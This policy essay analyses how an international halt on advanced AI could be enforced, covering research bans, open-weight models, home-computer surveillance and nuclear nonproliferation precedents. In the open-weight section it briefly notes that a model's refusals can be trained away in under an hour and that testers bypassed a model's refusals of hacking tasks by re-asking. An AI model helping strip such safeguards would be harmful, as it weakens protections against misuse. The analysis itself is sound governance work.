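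Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created. The law did not keep the basic ideas from other states. Spies had already passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union, which tested its first weapon in 1949. In an experiment at the Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1960s, a few young physicists with no weapons experience worked out a credible bomb design from public sources. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

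Nuclear weapons spread slowly mainly because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make. Limited access to chips could slow the spread of dangerous AI in the same way, but physics sets a minimum amount of material for a bomb, and nobody knows of a comparable minimum amount of compute for a dangerous AI. Leaked ideas could therefore weaken controls on AI more than they weakened controls on nuclear weapons.

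The Soviet biological weapons programme is a less encouraging precedent for a ban. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, then greatly expanded its secret work on anthrax, smallpox and plague. When an anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect. Even if the programme employed only 10,000 people on average, which is probably too low, they did 140,000 person-years of work in that time. The 1% chance of exposure per person assumed above would be far too optimistic for such a state.

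The convention had no inspectors, and Soviet scientists could not easily leave the country or contact foreigners. The MIRI draft would do better on inspection, and its offer of asylum might help researchers who want to leave or make contact abroad. But a biological weapons programme also needs laboratories and production plants, which inspectors can look for, while a small team looking for better algorithms might need only computers that it could legally own.

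Biologists have sometimes stopped dangerous work voluntarily. In 1974 they paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and at the Asilomar conference the next year they agreed on safety rules and prohibited the most dangerous experiments. In 2012 influenza researchers stopped work on making bird flu more transmissible. They planned a 60-day pause, which they extended to about a year. Both pauses were short, and the scientists expected to resume. Despite a consensus against using gene-edited human embryos to start pregnancies, He Jiankui announced in 2018 that edited twins had been born. A Chinese court later sentenced him to prison, and open attempts to repeat his work have been rare.

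Many people wanted knowledge of cryptography, and U.S. restrictions slowed its commercial use without stopping its spread. The United States treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes until 1996, and its agencies placed secrecy orders on hundreds of related patents. But academics published the central ideas in the 1970s, and a programmer released a strong encryption program in 1991 that soon spread abroad. Like cryptography, AI research is valuable to companies and easy to copy. A ban would probably slow it considerably by cutting off funding, publication and respectable careers, but the precedents give little reason to think it would stop a determined state or a small private group.

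### Open research

Plan A would publish nearly all research on advanced AI, including code, experiments and model designs. Model parameters, some data and most customers' use of AI would stay secret. Anyone could buy computing time in the research data centres to run experiments.

The plan accepts that ideas will leak, which is one reason it prefers adding chips to finding new algorithms. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) explains that the plan calls this reason reversibility, because governments can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm. Where companies did improve their methods, regulators would favour improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of training tasks.

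Publication should weaken the incentive to look for new algorithms, since a company could not keep its discoveries from competitors, but the effect might be small. Google published the transformer in 2017, and the free exchange of ideas has driven much of the field's progress. A company can also profit from being first to use a method, even if others copy it a few months later.

Open research makes cheating in legal data centres easier to spot. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that to study risks at AI companies, METR had to plan its questions in advance and justify each one. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss everything the companies had shared. If research were open, outsiders could look for problems they hadn't thought to ask about, and rival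 companies would have both the expertise and the motive to report violations. But openness would also give away extremely valuable company secrets and much of the American lead over China.

### What a covert project would gain

Plan A very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects if research were open, 47% if researchers worked inside a guarded perimeter but could go home, and 14% if they could neither leave nor send messages out. The table applies these shares to three possible rates of progress over ten years. Each share multiplies the exponent, so if half the progress leaked, a hundredfold improvement would give a covert project a tenfold one.

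| Share that leaks | Legal research cuts compute needs 59,000-fold | 100-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 1,600-fold | 22-fold | 4.7-fold |
| 47% | 170-fold | 8.7-fold | 3.0-fold |
| 14% | 4.7-fold | 1.9-fold | 1.4-fold |

If progress cut the compute needed threefold each year, the total cut over ten years would be 59,000-fold. Even if the research were kept almost perfectly secret, a covert project would still gain a 4.7-fold cut, about as much as it would from completely open research that had slowed to tenfold a decade. The covert project discussed in the previous section, with 500,000 H100e, needed a 6.3-fold cut to reach its nearer target in a one-year run. With open research, leaks alone would supply this in about 2.5 years if progress continued at threefold a year, and in 12 years if it slowed to tenfold a decade. The risk from open research is therefore tolerable if governments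 can slow the development of new algorithms, but very large otherwise.

It is unclear whether this research can be slowed. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, researchers find a promising route to continual learning, meaning AI that keeps learning from small amounts of data while it works. Companies all over the world notice at once. The method would be worth a lot of money, but it would undermine safety tests done before release, and the AI Futures Project calls it "a huge gift" to any covert projects. Regulators could ban further work, but everyone would still know what they had already read.

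Most cases would be less obvious than this one. A company might publish a dataset that seems only to make its model more pleasant to use, and other researchers might find months later that it also makes models more capable. Regulators in dozens of countries would have to judge such cases, often against the wishes of their countries' companies. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, in which the plan's authors answer an AI policy researcher, proposes tradable permits for several other parts of the plan but admits that they are harder to use for limits on algorithmic progress.

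Adding compute would also make things worse if the agreement collapsed. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* cites the researcher Tom Davidson's objection that the plan would accumulate "dry tinder", a large stock of chips that companies could quickly turn to forbidden research. The paper suggests a version that limits compute instead of algorithms, and acknowledges that this would be easier to enforce. But open research would then keep reducing the number of chips a holdout needs.

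The authors chose open research mainly because they fear bad regulation more than covert projects. That is reasonable if inspectors are likely to find such projects, but it is hard to undo because governments could not make published methods secret again. If governments restricted research at first, they could still open it later.

### When AI agents do the research

Interviews and whistleblower programmes work only if people do the research, and AI systems now do a growing part of it at the leading companies. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. OpenAI said the same month in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". This system does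 well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still choose the research priorities.

Outside evidence is less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

By September 2026, public measurements had not found a self-sustaining acceleration, in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next enough to keep progress accelerating. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no clear change of pace. Ramez Naam's *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) found that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat. These measures could miss a recent change inside the companies, and Amodei wrote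 in September that AI had begun to improve itself across the industry.

Enforcement could become harder well before any such acceleration. If ten people with AI agents could do the work of 100, the covert project in the earlier example would have a 10% chance of being exposed each year, down from 63%. It would also have less need to recruit known experts, so tracking where they work would be less likely to expose it.

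Agents need chips, though, and a covert project would have to divide its chips between running agents, testing their ideas and training new models. Automated research therefore makes chip controls more important. It also gives inspectors more to check. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, existing AI systems did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building ASI, so inspectors could concentrate on preventing new training. If a model can do useful AI research, inspectors must also find out what people are using it for, which Scher and colleagues say would be harder and more expensive, and might even become impossible. Plan A would confine AI systems that do AI research to monitored data centres, but this would not cover copies that people already run on their own hardware.

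### The cost to civil liberties

A ban on research would punish people for teaching or publishing ideas. Scher and colleagues say the penalties might have to be severe, and suggest that governments could consider treating deliberate attempts to build ASI as crimes against humanity. In the United States, such a ban might violate the constitutional right to free speech. The *Progressive* case could have settled whether the government may keep privately developed nuclear ideas secret, but it ended before the Supreme Court ruled.

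According to MIRI, the agreement's technical body could also change the definition of banned research immediately if waiting would be dangerous, and the change would last 30 days unless the Executive Council objected. This makes sense as a response to a sudden discovery, but it could make a scientist's ordinary work illegal overnight.

Scher and colleagues answer that uncontrolled development is a greater threat to freedom, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of a superintelligence. They point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear publications, and they propose narrow powers, international control and transparency as safeguards. Their argument about freedom is persuasive if superintelligence is close and developers can control it, but it doesn't show that governments would keep the powers narrow.

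Plan A avoids censorship, but regulators would still decide which research may continue. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes Krier's complaint that "a cadre of elites" would make this decision. The authors reply that American and Chinese regulators would ban only egregiously dangerous research, and that the public could see all the evidence. They concede that more government power is a disadvantage if one expects governments to use it badly. Public evidence would help courts and journalists expose an unjustified ban, but it wouldn't force either government to lift the ban.

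Astral Codex Ten warns that stopping progress in chips and algorithms entirely could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or slower economic growth. Delaying restrictions could make them more intrusive. While dangerous research needs large computers, most restrictions fall on a few companies and several thousand specialists. If ordinary computers became sufficient, governments would have to monitor private homes or give up enforcement. Scher and colleagues defend an early, narrow ban as a way to avoid that choice.

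## What can be done about open-weight models and small groups?

Several companies publish the weights (parameters) of their models, so small groups already run capable AI on hardware that no government monitors. A state or company that breaks an agreement has leaders to negotiate with, assets to freeze and staff who might inform on it. The users of a published model are numerous and mostly anonymous. They don't need a government's support, and each has a complete copy of it.

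The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) explains that release is irreversible because the developer can no longer ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model once the weights are out. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* adds that a model on local hardware needs no connection to a data centre, so nobody can detect its use in weapons work, and concludes that safeguards modelled on nuclear inspections are no longer sufficient.

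A leak has the same effect as a release. In 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to its LLaMA models, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte. That much data fits on a cheap portable drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second office connection could send it in a little over two hours.

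### Running, modifying, copying and training

How much chip controls can limit a group depends on what the group wants to do with a model. The table gives rough examples, assuming chips run at 40% of full speed.

| Activity | Example | Hardware needed | Do chip controls reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a published model | A model with 235 billion parameters | Four H100s | No |
| Modifying it | Training away its refusals with a small set of examples | The same chips, for under an hour | Only if the change is very large |
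| Training on another model's outputs | A small model that learns from 100 billion tokens | Sixteen H100s for 11 days | Barely |
| Training a new model | A match for the leading open models of 2025 | 10,000 H100s for two weeks | Yes |

Running a model mainly takes memory, because the chips have to hold its parameters. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, while the model in the first row, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, needs 235 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, plus some working space. The MIRI draft leaves clusters with up to 1,280 gigabytes unmonitored, which is enough for a model with a trillion parameters. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already exceeded their training limit by mid-2025. Developers had published many of these models, so Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using them.

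For training, a common rule is

FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, a word or piece of a word, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion of its parameters at a time, so further training on 10 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The draft begins monitoring at 10²² FLOP, over 7,000 times as much. No limit on compute could plausibly catch somebody removing a model's refusals, and often they don't need to. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times.

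Larger changes are easier to prevent, because the draft also limits further training of existing models. Scher and colleagues want the agreement's technical body to watch for new prompting methods that make an old model much better at a critical task. Anyone with a copy of the model could use such a method without further training.

The third row of the table is an example of distillation, in which a model that uses 3 billion parameters at a time is trained on 100 billion tokens generated by a published model. This takes about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the draft's monitoring threshold, though generating text uses chips inefficiently and would probably take longer than the table suggests. But a small group that distils a model it already has mostly gets a version that takes less compute to run. To gain new abilities, it needs the outputs of a stronger model, which is usually closed. The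 closed model's developer can limit each customer's usage and look for accounts that collect answers in bulk, so the developer's controls matter more here than controls on chips.

Training a new model from scratch is much harder for a small group. According to Epoch AI, the leading open models of 2025 and January 2026 whose training compute is known each took about 4 to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. With the same methods, sixteen H100s would need 20 to 30 years to complete one such run.

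### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson, May 2026) estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months.

The real lag may be longer than four months. Open models trailed the frontier by an average of 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. Either the frontier moved unusually fast in early 2026, or the four-month estimate is too low. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

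In July 2026, AISI found that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that simulation, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on a well-protected company.

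The open models were also cheap. A full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with the closed model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 840 attempts with it for $1,000.

These comparisons don't show that open models will soon match the best closed ones. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest advances in hacking ability that AISI had seen, while GLM-5.2 performed at the level of older models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese open model, beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models. It suggests distillation as a possible reason for the gap. That would make sense if closed models refuse most requests to attack real software, because developers who train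 on their outputs would then get few good examples.

If a closed developer trains a model that would be dangerous in anyone's hands, the lag between closed and open models may give governments only four to seven months to impose a halt before another company publishes the weights of a similar one. If the halt begins before any such model exists, the open models in circulation will be weaker than the best closed ones, and the remaining danger is that people find ways to improve them.

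### Controlling release

Governments can still control the supply of new open models, because few organisations can produce them. In Epoch AI's data, the strongest open models up to the spring of 2026 came from four Chinese companies: Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. An agreement that included China could cut off most of the supply by regulating a handful of firms, but an American law alone would do little to reduce it.

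A full halt would forbid new training runs of this size. A more modest rule would let companies train such models but require government approval before publishing the weights. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States start working with China on common standards for open models that could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Examiners would have to test each model with its refusals removed, since a determined user would run it that way.

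The rule would fail if examiners approved a model and someone later found a dangerous use for it. It would also do nothing about leaks unless developers protected their weights much better. Even when it worked, it would have drawbacks. AISI notes that open models let users keep their data private and run a system that no company can change or withdraw, and its own researchers use them for safety work. Still, a government can correct a mistaken delay by allowing the release later, whereas it can't undo a release.

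New suppliers might also appear. A group with a thousand H100s, which cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in about five months. It would also need skilled staff and more computing power for experiments, but either a large company or a rich individual could afford this.

### Using the delay

Some researchers think that trying to keep dangerous capabilities out of people's hands is the wrong main strategy. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls for making the most of "adaptation buffers", which she considers more realistic and less authoritarian. An adaptation buffer is the time between when a capability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely accessible (*Helen Toner*, The Cognitive Revolution). Society can use that time to prepare for misuse.

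Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that limiting who gets advanced AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They want governments to complement restrictions by reducing the harm that a given capability does once it has spread.

Defenders can prepare for hacking by using the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have open models that can exploit them. But four to seven months is very little time for a hospital or water company that runs old software. Preparing for engineered diseases would take longer, because governments might have to improve the screening of DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and build better ventilation.

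Controls on release could make the buffer much longer. Without them, a small group can wait for somebody to publish a suitable model, which currently takes months. If nobody publishes or leaks one, the group has to train its own. With the sixteen-chip cluster discussed earlier, it would have to wait about three to seven years before starting a training run that could match a leading 2025 model, if the compute needed fell three- to tenfold a year. Slower research would lengthen the wait.

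Adaptation suits dangers that defences can reduce, such as hacking. It offers much less against ASI. Scher and colleagues doubt that any defence could contain ASI, and if they are right, the extra years would help only if governments used them to keep it out of everyone's reach.

### Watching home computers

If better methods let ordinary computers train dangerous systems, governments could try to control those computers too. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and say that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable" in any case. In their draft, they ask only for reasonable efforts to track sales of more than one H100-equivalent, so that officials notice when someone is assembling a large cluster. They considered registering every such chip but didn't expect many to remain unaccounted for once inspectors had catalogued the clusters.

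Plan A has a fallback for consumer hardware. According to a passage quoted in a comment on Astral Codex Ten, governments might have to act if its production seemed likely to roughly double. They could cap the number of chips and let companies trade permits, redesign consumer chips so that they couldn't train AI, or cap only the chips that hadn't been redesigned.

Other readers doubted that a redesign would work, because AI and computer graphics both rely on multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, and manufacturers would have a strong incentive to design chips that fell just outside the rules. One reader feared that the rules would then expand to cover nearly every computer. Another answered that AI chips are already quite different from graphics cards, and that banning AI chips would make training about ten times as expensive.

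Even if that is right, a tenfold increase in cost would provide only a limited delay. If better methods cut the compute needed threefold a year, they would cancel the increase in about two years, or in one year if they cut it tenfold. Redesigned chips also wouldn't affect existing computers, which people could keep for years.

### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what a civilisation would have to do if destruction became very easy. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. In one of his counterfactual examples, anyone can make a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal between sheets of glass.

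Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from doing what nearly everyone opposes, and no institution can reliably solve global cooperation problems. People also have such varied motives that at least a few would cause mass destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it.

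Ordinary policing would not be enough if very many people had the means to destroy civilisation. Suppose a million people could each do so, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year. The chance that at least one would try is about 63% a year. If police stopped 99% of attempts, the yearly risk would fall to 1%, but the risk over fifty years would still be 39%. Cutting the fifty-year risk to 5% would require stopping about 99.9% of attempts.

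Bostrom describes what a sufficient surveillance system might look like. Everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, software would look for suspicious behaviour, and officials would review the recordings and intervene. He uses the example to show what controlling a dangerous technology could require and doesn't propose installing the system now. He also leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true.

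Surveillance on this scale could cause a catastrophe of its own. Whoever ran it could suppress opposition, perhaps permanently, and Bostrom acknowledges that even building the system as a precaution would create this risk. It would also make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each year, about 800,000 innocent people would be suspected annually. And it would have to cover the whole world, because a single country that refused to take part could shelter the people the system was meant to stop.

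Another objection is that destruction may never become so easy. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that an attacker with an AI adviser still has to buy equipment and materials, and may not understand why a step failed. Others replied that the attacker could ask the model how to get past each obstacle. This is partly an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on the weapon.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that extraordinary measures need strong justification because they are so burdensome. It notes that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though the need for enriched uranium made them somewhat enforceable. If home computers became powerful enough for dangerous AI, governments would face such burdens without a similar bottleneck to make enforcement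 easier.

Unlike in Bostrom's example, the builder of a dangerous ASI need not want to destroy anything. Someone might train one for money or out of curiosity, believing it to be safe. Far more people have those motives than want to end civilisation. If a home computer were enough to build ASI, enforcement that missed even a very small fraction of attempts could miss too many.

Bostrom also discusses limiting dangerous technologies before they arrive. Controls on chips and research are attempts to do this, and they would intrude on far fewer people than the surveillance he describes.

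### Where legible enforcement fails

If someone publishes or leaks a model that is dangerous just to run, enforcement against small groups fails almost at once. Governments could remove the model from popular websites, and they could watch large data centres to limit how many copies one user could run. But they could not find every copy, so they would have to rely on defences against whatever the model could do.

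If no such model escapes, enforcement still weakens, but more slowly, as the hardware needed to train one shrinks. Scher and colleagues expect finding clusters to become quite difficult below about 100 H100s. A gaming computer with a powerful graphics card has between a tenth and a third of the capacity of one H100, so the requirement would have to fall another 300- to 1,000-fold from there before one such computer was enough. That would take roughly five to six years if the requirement fell threefold a year, or two and a half to three years if it fell tenfold a year. It would take longer for home computers without such a card, which are far weaker.

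During those years, sales records and informants could still expose some groups, but neither government could be sure that the other had none. Astral Codex Ten puts the limit for agreements between rivals at the point where academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous system, because anyone could then be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Once private individuals could train such a system on a computer they already own, inspecting data centres would no longer prevent it. The only way to enforce a ban would then be to watch what people do at home.

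## How well have states been stopped from building forbidden weapons?

Nobody has tried to enforce a ban on AI in private homes, but governments have spent decades trying to keep other governments from building nuclear weapons. They have used much the same measures that supporters of a halt would use against a state that kept developing forbidden AI.

### The graduated measures

Scher and colleagues propose that a coalition first try to persuade reluctant states by offering benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted work. If a state still refused, the coalition could increase the pressure in stages.

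| Measure | What it could do to an AI holdout | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Offer security, trade or permitted AI in return for inspections | The holdout has to want what the coalition offers |
| Trade limits | Withhold AI chips and the machines that make them | Chips already in the country keep working |
| Sanctions and visa bans | Make the project costly for the economy, officials and researchers | They work slowly, and large trading partners may not join |
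| Cyber disruption | Damage power and cooling systems, or corrupt training runs | The holdout can repair the damage |
| Seizure or destruction of hardware | Remove the chips | Attackers must know where the chips are, and they risk a war |

Governments could skip some of these steps if a project seemed close to finishing, and might have to because the milder measures are slow. An Iranian opposition group exposed a secret uranium plant at Natanz in 2002, the UN Security Council first imposed sanctions in 2006, and Iran agreed to freeze parts of its programme only in November 2013. A hidden AI project that needed three years would have finished long before then.

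### Iraq

A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium, which forms inside reactors, or a larger amount of highly enriched uranium. States usually enrich uranium in centrifuges, which spin it at high speed to concentrate the part that can sustain a nuclear explosion.

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor in Iraq that had not yet started operating. Former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak later said the raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by as much as 15 years. The political scientist Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that it caused no substantial delay. Iraqi scientists had estimated that the reactor could make about 2 kilograms of plutonium a year, and even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5. French technicians worked there every day, and the Iraqis would have had to move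 highly radioactive rods about 1,200 times unnoticed to divert enough plutonium for one bomb. France could also have stopped supplying fuel.

After the raid, Saddam Hussein freed his leading nuclear physicist from prison and told him to build a bomb in secret. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the destruction of Osirak while work on the bomb went on elsewhere. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and planned to build 1,000, which its chief physicist expected to be ready in 1993 or 1994.

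Defenders of the raid reply that it pushed Iraq from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved very difficult. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concludes that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Reiter dates Iraq's pursuit of a bomb to before the raid, partly on the word of a former Iraqi scientist whose honesty others have questioned. Both agree that the raid made Iraq try harder. According to Braut-Hegghammer, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years after the raid.

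The 1991 Gulf War stopped Iraq's nuclear programme, although bombing alone did not finish it. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, explain that the United States and its allies had limited success against Iraq's nuclear plants because they did not know which plants existed or where they were. UN inspectors found and dismantled much of the programme after the war. Enforcement had worked better than US leaders realised, and in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because they wrongly believed that the programme had restarted.

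### Libya and North Korea

Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme without an attack on its nuclear sites. It had bought centrifuge equipment from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In October 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying more of this equipment, and in December Libya renounced the programme and agreed to let foreign experts remove it. Libya had been under sanctions for years, and its leaders had just seen Iraq invaded and had reason to fear the same, so it is hard to say which measure mattered most. Libya was also far from having a working bomb.

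In 2011, NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, the leader who had made the deal. North Korean officials have since cited Libya as a reason to keep their weapons. Promises of security may not persuade an AI holdout to give up its chips if it doubts that it will be safe afterward.

North Korea is the clearest failure. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted about eight years, until the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment and the agreement collapsed. North Korea left the treaty in 2003, tested its first bomb in 2006 and has kept its weapons through many rounds of UN sanctions. Attacking it would have been far more dangerous than the raid on Osirak. Reiter quotes an American general who expected North Korea to respond to an attack by invading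 South Korea.

The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* cites the freeze as evidence that engagement works better than isolation against states developing nuclear weapons. The freeze achieved more than the later sanctions, but it lasted only as long as the political agreement behind it.

### Iran

Iran's nuclear program has faced sabotage, sanctions, negotiation and bombing. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built, attacked the centrifuges at Natanz around 2009. It put nearly 1,000 of about 9,000 out of use, according to *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict. But the Cato Institute reports that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium rose from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) calls the evidence of Stuxnet's effect circumstantial and thinks the worm may have helped Iran on balance.

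The 2015 agreement achieved much more. Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, sent most of its enriched uranium abroad and accepted close inspection, and other countries lifted or suspended many of their sanctions. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. By June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the roughly 90% typical of weapons. Gulf News' *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* reports that this could theoretically be enough for ten bombs if enriched further.

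Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Estimates of how long this delayed Iran's nuclear program varied widely. An early American intelligence report put the delay at a few months (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, 2025). A Pentagon spokesman later said one to two years but gave no evidence, according to The Algemeiner's *Iranian Nuclear Program Degraded by Up to Two Years, Pentagon Says* (2025). According to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*, Israel's atomic energy commission said "many years", while the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the UN, thought Iran could resume enrichment within months.

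The strikes also ended most inspections. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* says that IAEA inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025. They have not entered the bombed sites since, and they cannot say where the highly enriched uranium is. They also don't know the exact location of an enrichment plant near Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that a second war began in February 2026 and that attackers hit nuclear facilities again.

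The IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 in September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says the Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China opposed the vote and can veto any new measure. In November, Iran's nuclear chief said the country had built underground sites because of the threat of attack, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

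By late November 2026, there was still no verified evidence that Iran had used the gap in inspections to move towards a bomb. The attacks may therefore have gained valuable time, but other governments now know much less about how much time is left.

### How much time do attacks gain?

Kreps and Fuhrmann, in *Attacking the Atom*, studied 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. They found that peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks caused less delay, often because the attackers missed or did not know where the important sites were. Delays are hard to measure because nobody can observe what the programme would have achieved without the attack, so estimates for Osirak range from no substantial delay to 15 years.

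Fuhrmann and Kreps attribute the earlier successes to the targets' weaknesses. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, when Israel bombed its reactor, had each concentrated vital equipment in one place. Iraq also depended on France, which refused to help it rebuild. Iran, by contrast, had spread out its facilities and trained people who could repair them.

Braut-Hegghammer's Belfer Center paper suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how far a programme has advanced. A state with little equipment may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. A state that has mastered the technology can rebuild sooner, and the attack may convince its leaders that they need a bomb.

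Attacks have therefore worked best when the target state was still far from having a weapon. Kreps and Fuhrmann point out that early attacks are the hardest to justify under international law. The MIRI draft would partly solve this problem for AI by letting members act against a forbidden project before it produced a dangerous system. But states that had not signed might still regard an attack as illegal.

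### What carries over to AI

The narrow supply chain for AI chips makes enforcement easier. During the Second World War, Norwegian saboteurs and Allied aircraft attacked a plant in occupied Norway because the German nuclear programme had no other source of heavy water. Similarly, an AI holdout without its own advanced chip factories could not easily replace lost chips if the coalition maintained an embargo. By contrast, Iran makes its own centrifuges, and Iraq managed to buy centrifuge technology from West Germany in the 1980s.

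Large data centres are also easy to find and disable, but small clusters are harder to find, like Iraq's hidden plants in 1991. A coalition led by the United States and China would have more leverage over trade than the governments now pressing Iran, because a holdout could not turn to either country for help against the other.

Software is much harder to destroy than a reactor. A project that keeps copies of its models and code elsewhere loses only hardware in an attack, and better methods can make up for lost hardware. If an attack destroyed 90% of a project's chips and its methods became three times as efficient each year, the remaining chips could do the same work as the original stock after about two years. If governments had slowed the efficiency gains to 1.2-fold a year, recovery would take more than twelve years. An attack on chips therefore delays a project much longer when restrictions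 on research are working.

AI development also leaves less evidence than a nuclear weapons programme. Nuclear inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium production because it needs large plants or gives off detectable emissions (Allison and Herzog, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, 2025). Assembling the weapon is much easier to hide. Syria cleared the site of its bombed reactor, but inspectors still found traces of uranium there in 2008. A forbidden training run uses electricity and produces heat, but so does permitted work in a data centre, and wiping the disks could remove most of the evidence afterwards.

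Finally, AI has many more uses than a bomb. A state that gives up nuclear weapons can still run nuclear power stations, but one that joins a halt gives up whatever growth and medical progress more advanced AI might have brought. The coalition can offer access to existing AI, which may satisfy some governments. Others will see more to gain from cheating, and companies inside the coalition will want to keep selling to them.

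### How reliable would enforcement have to be?

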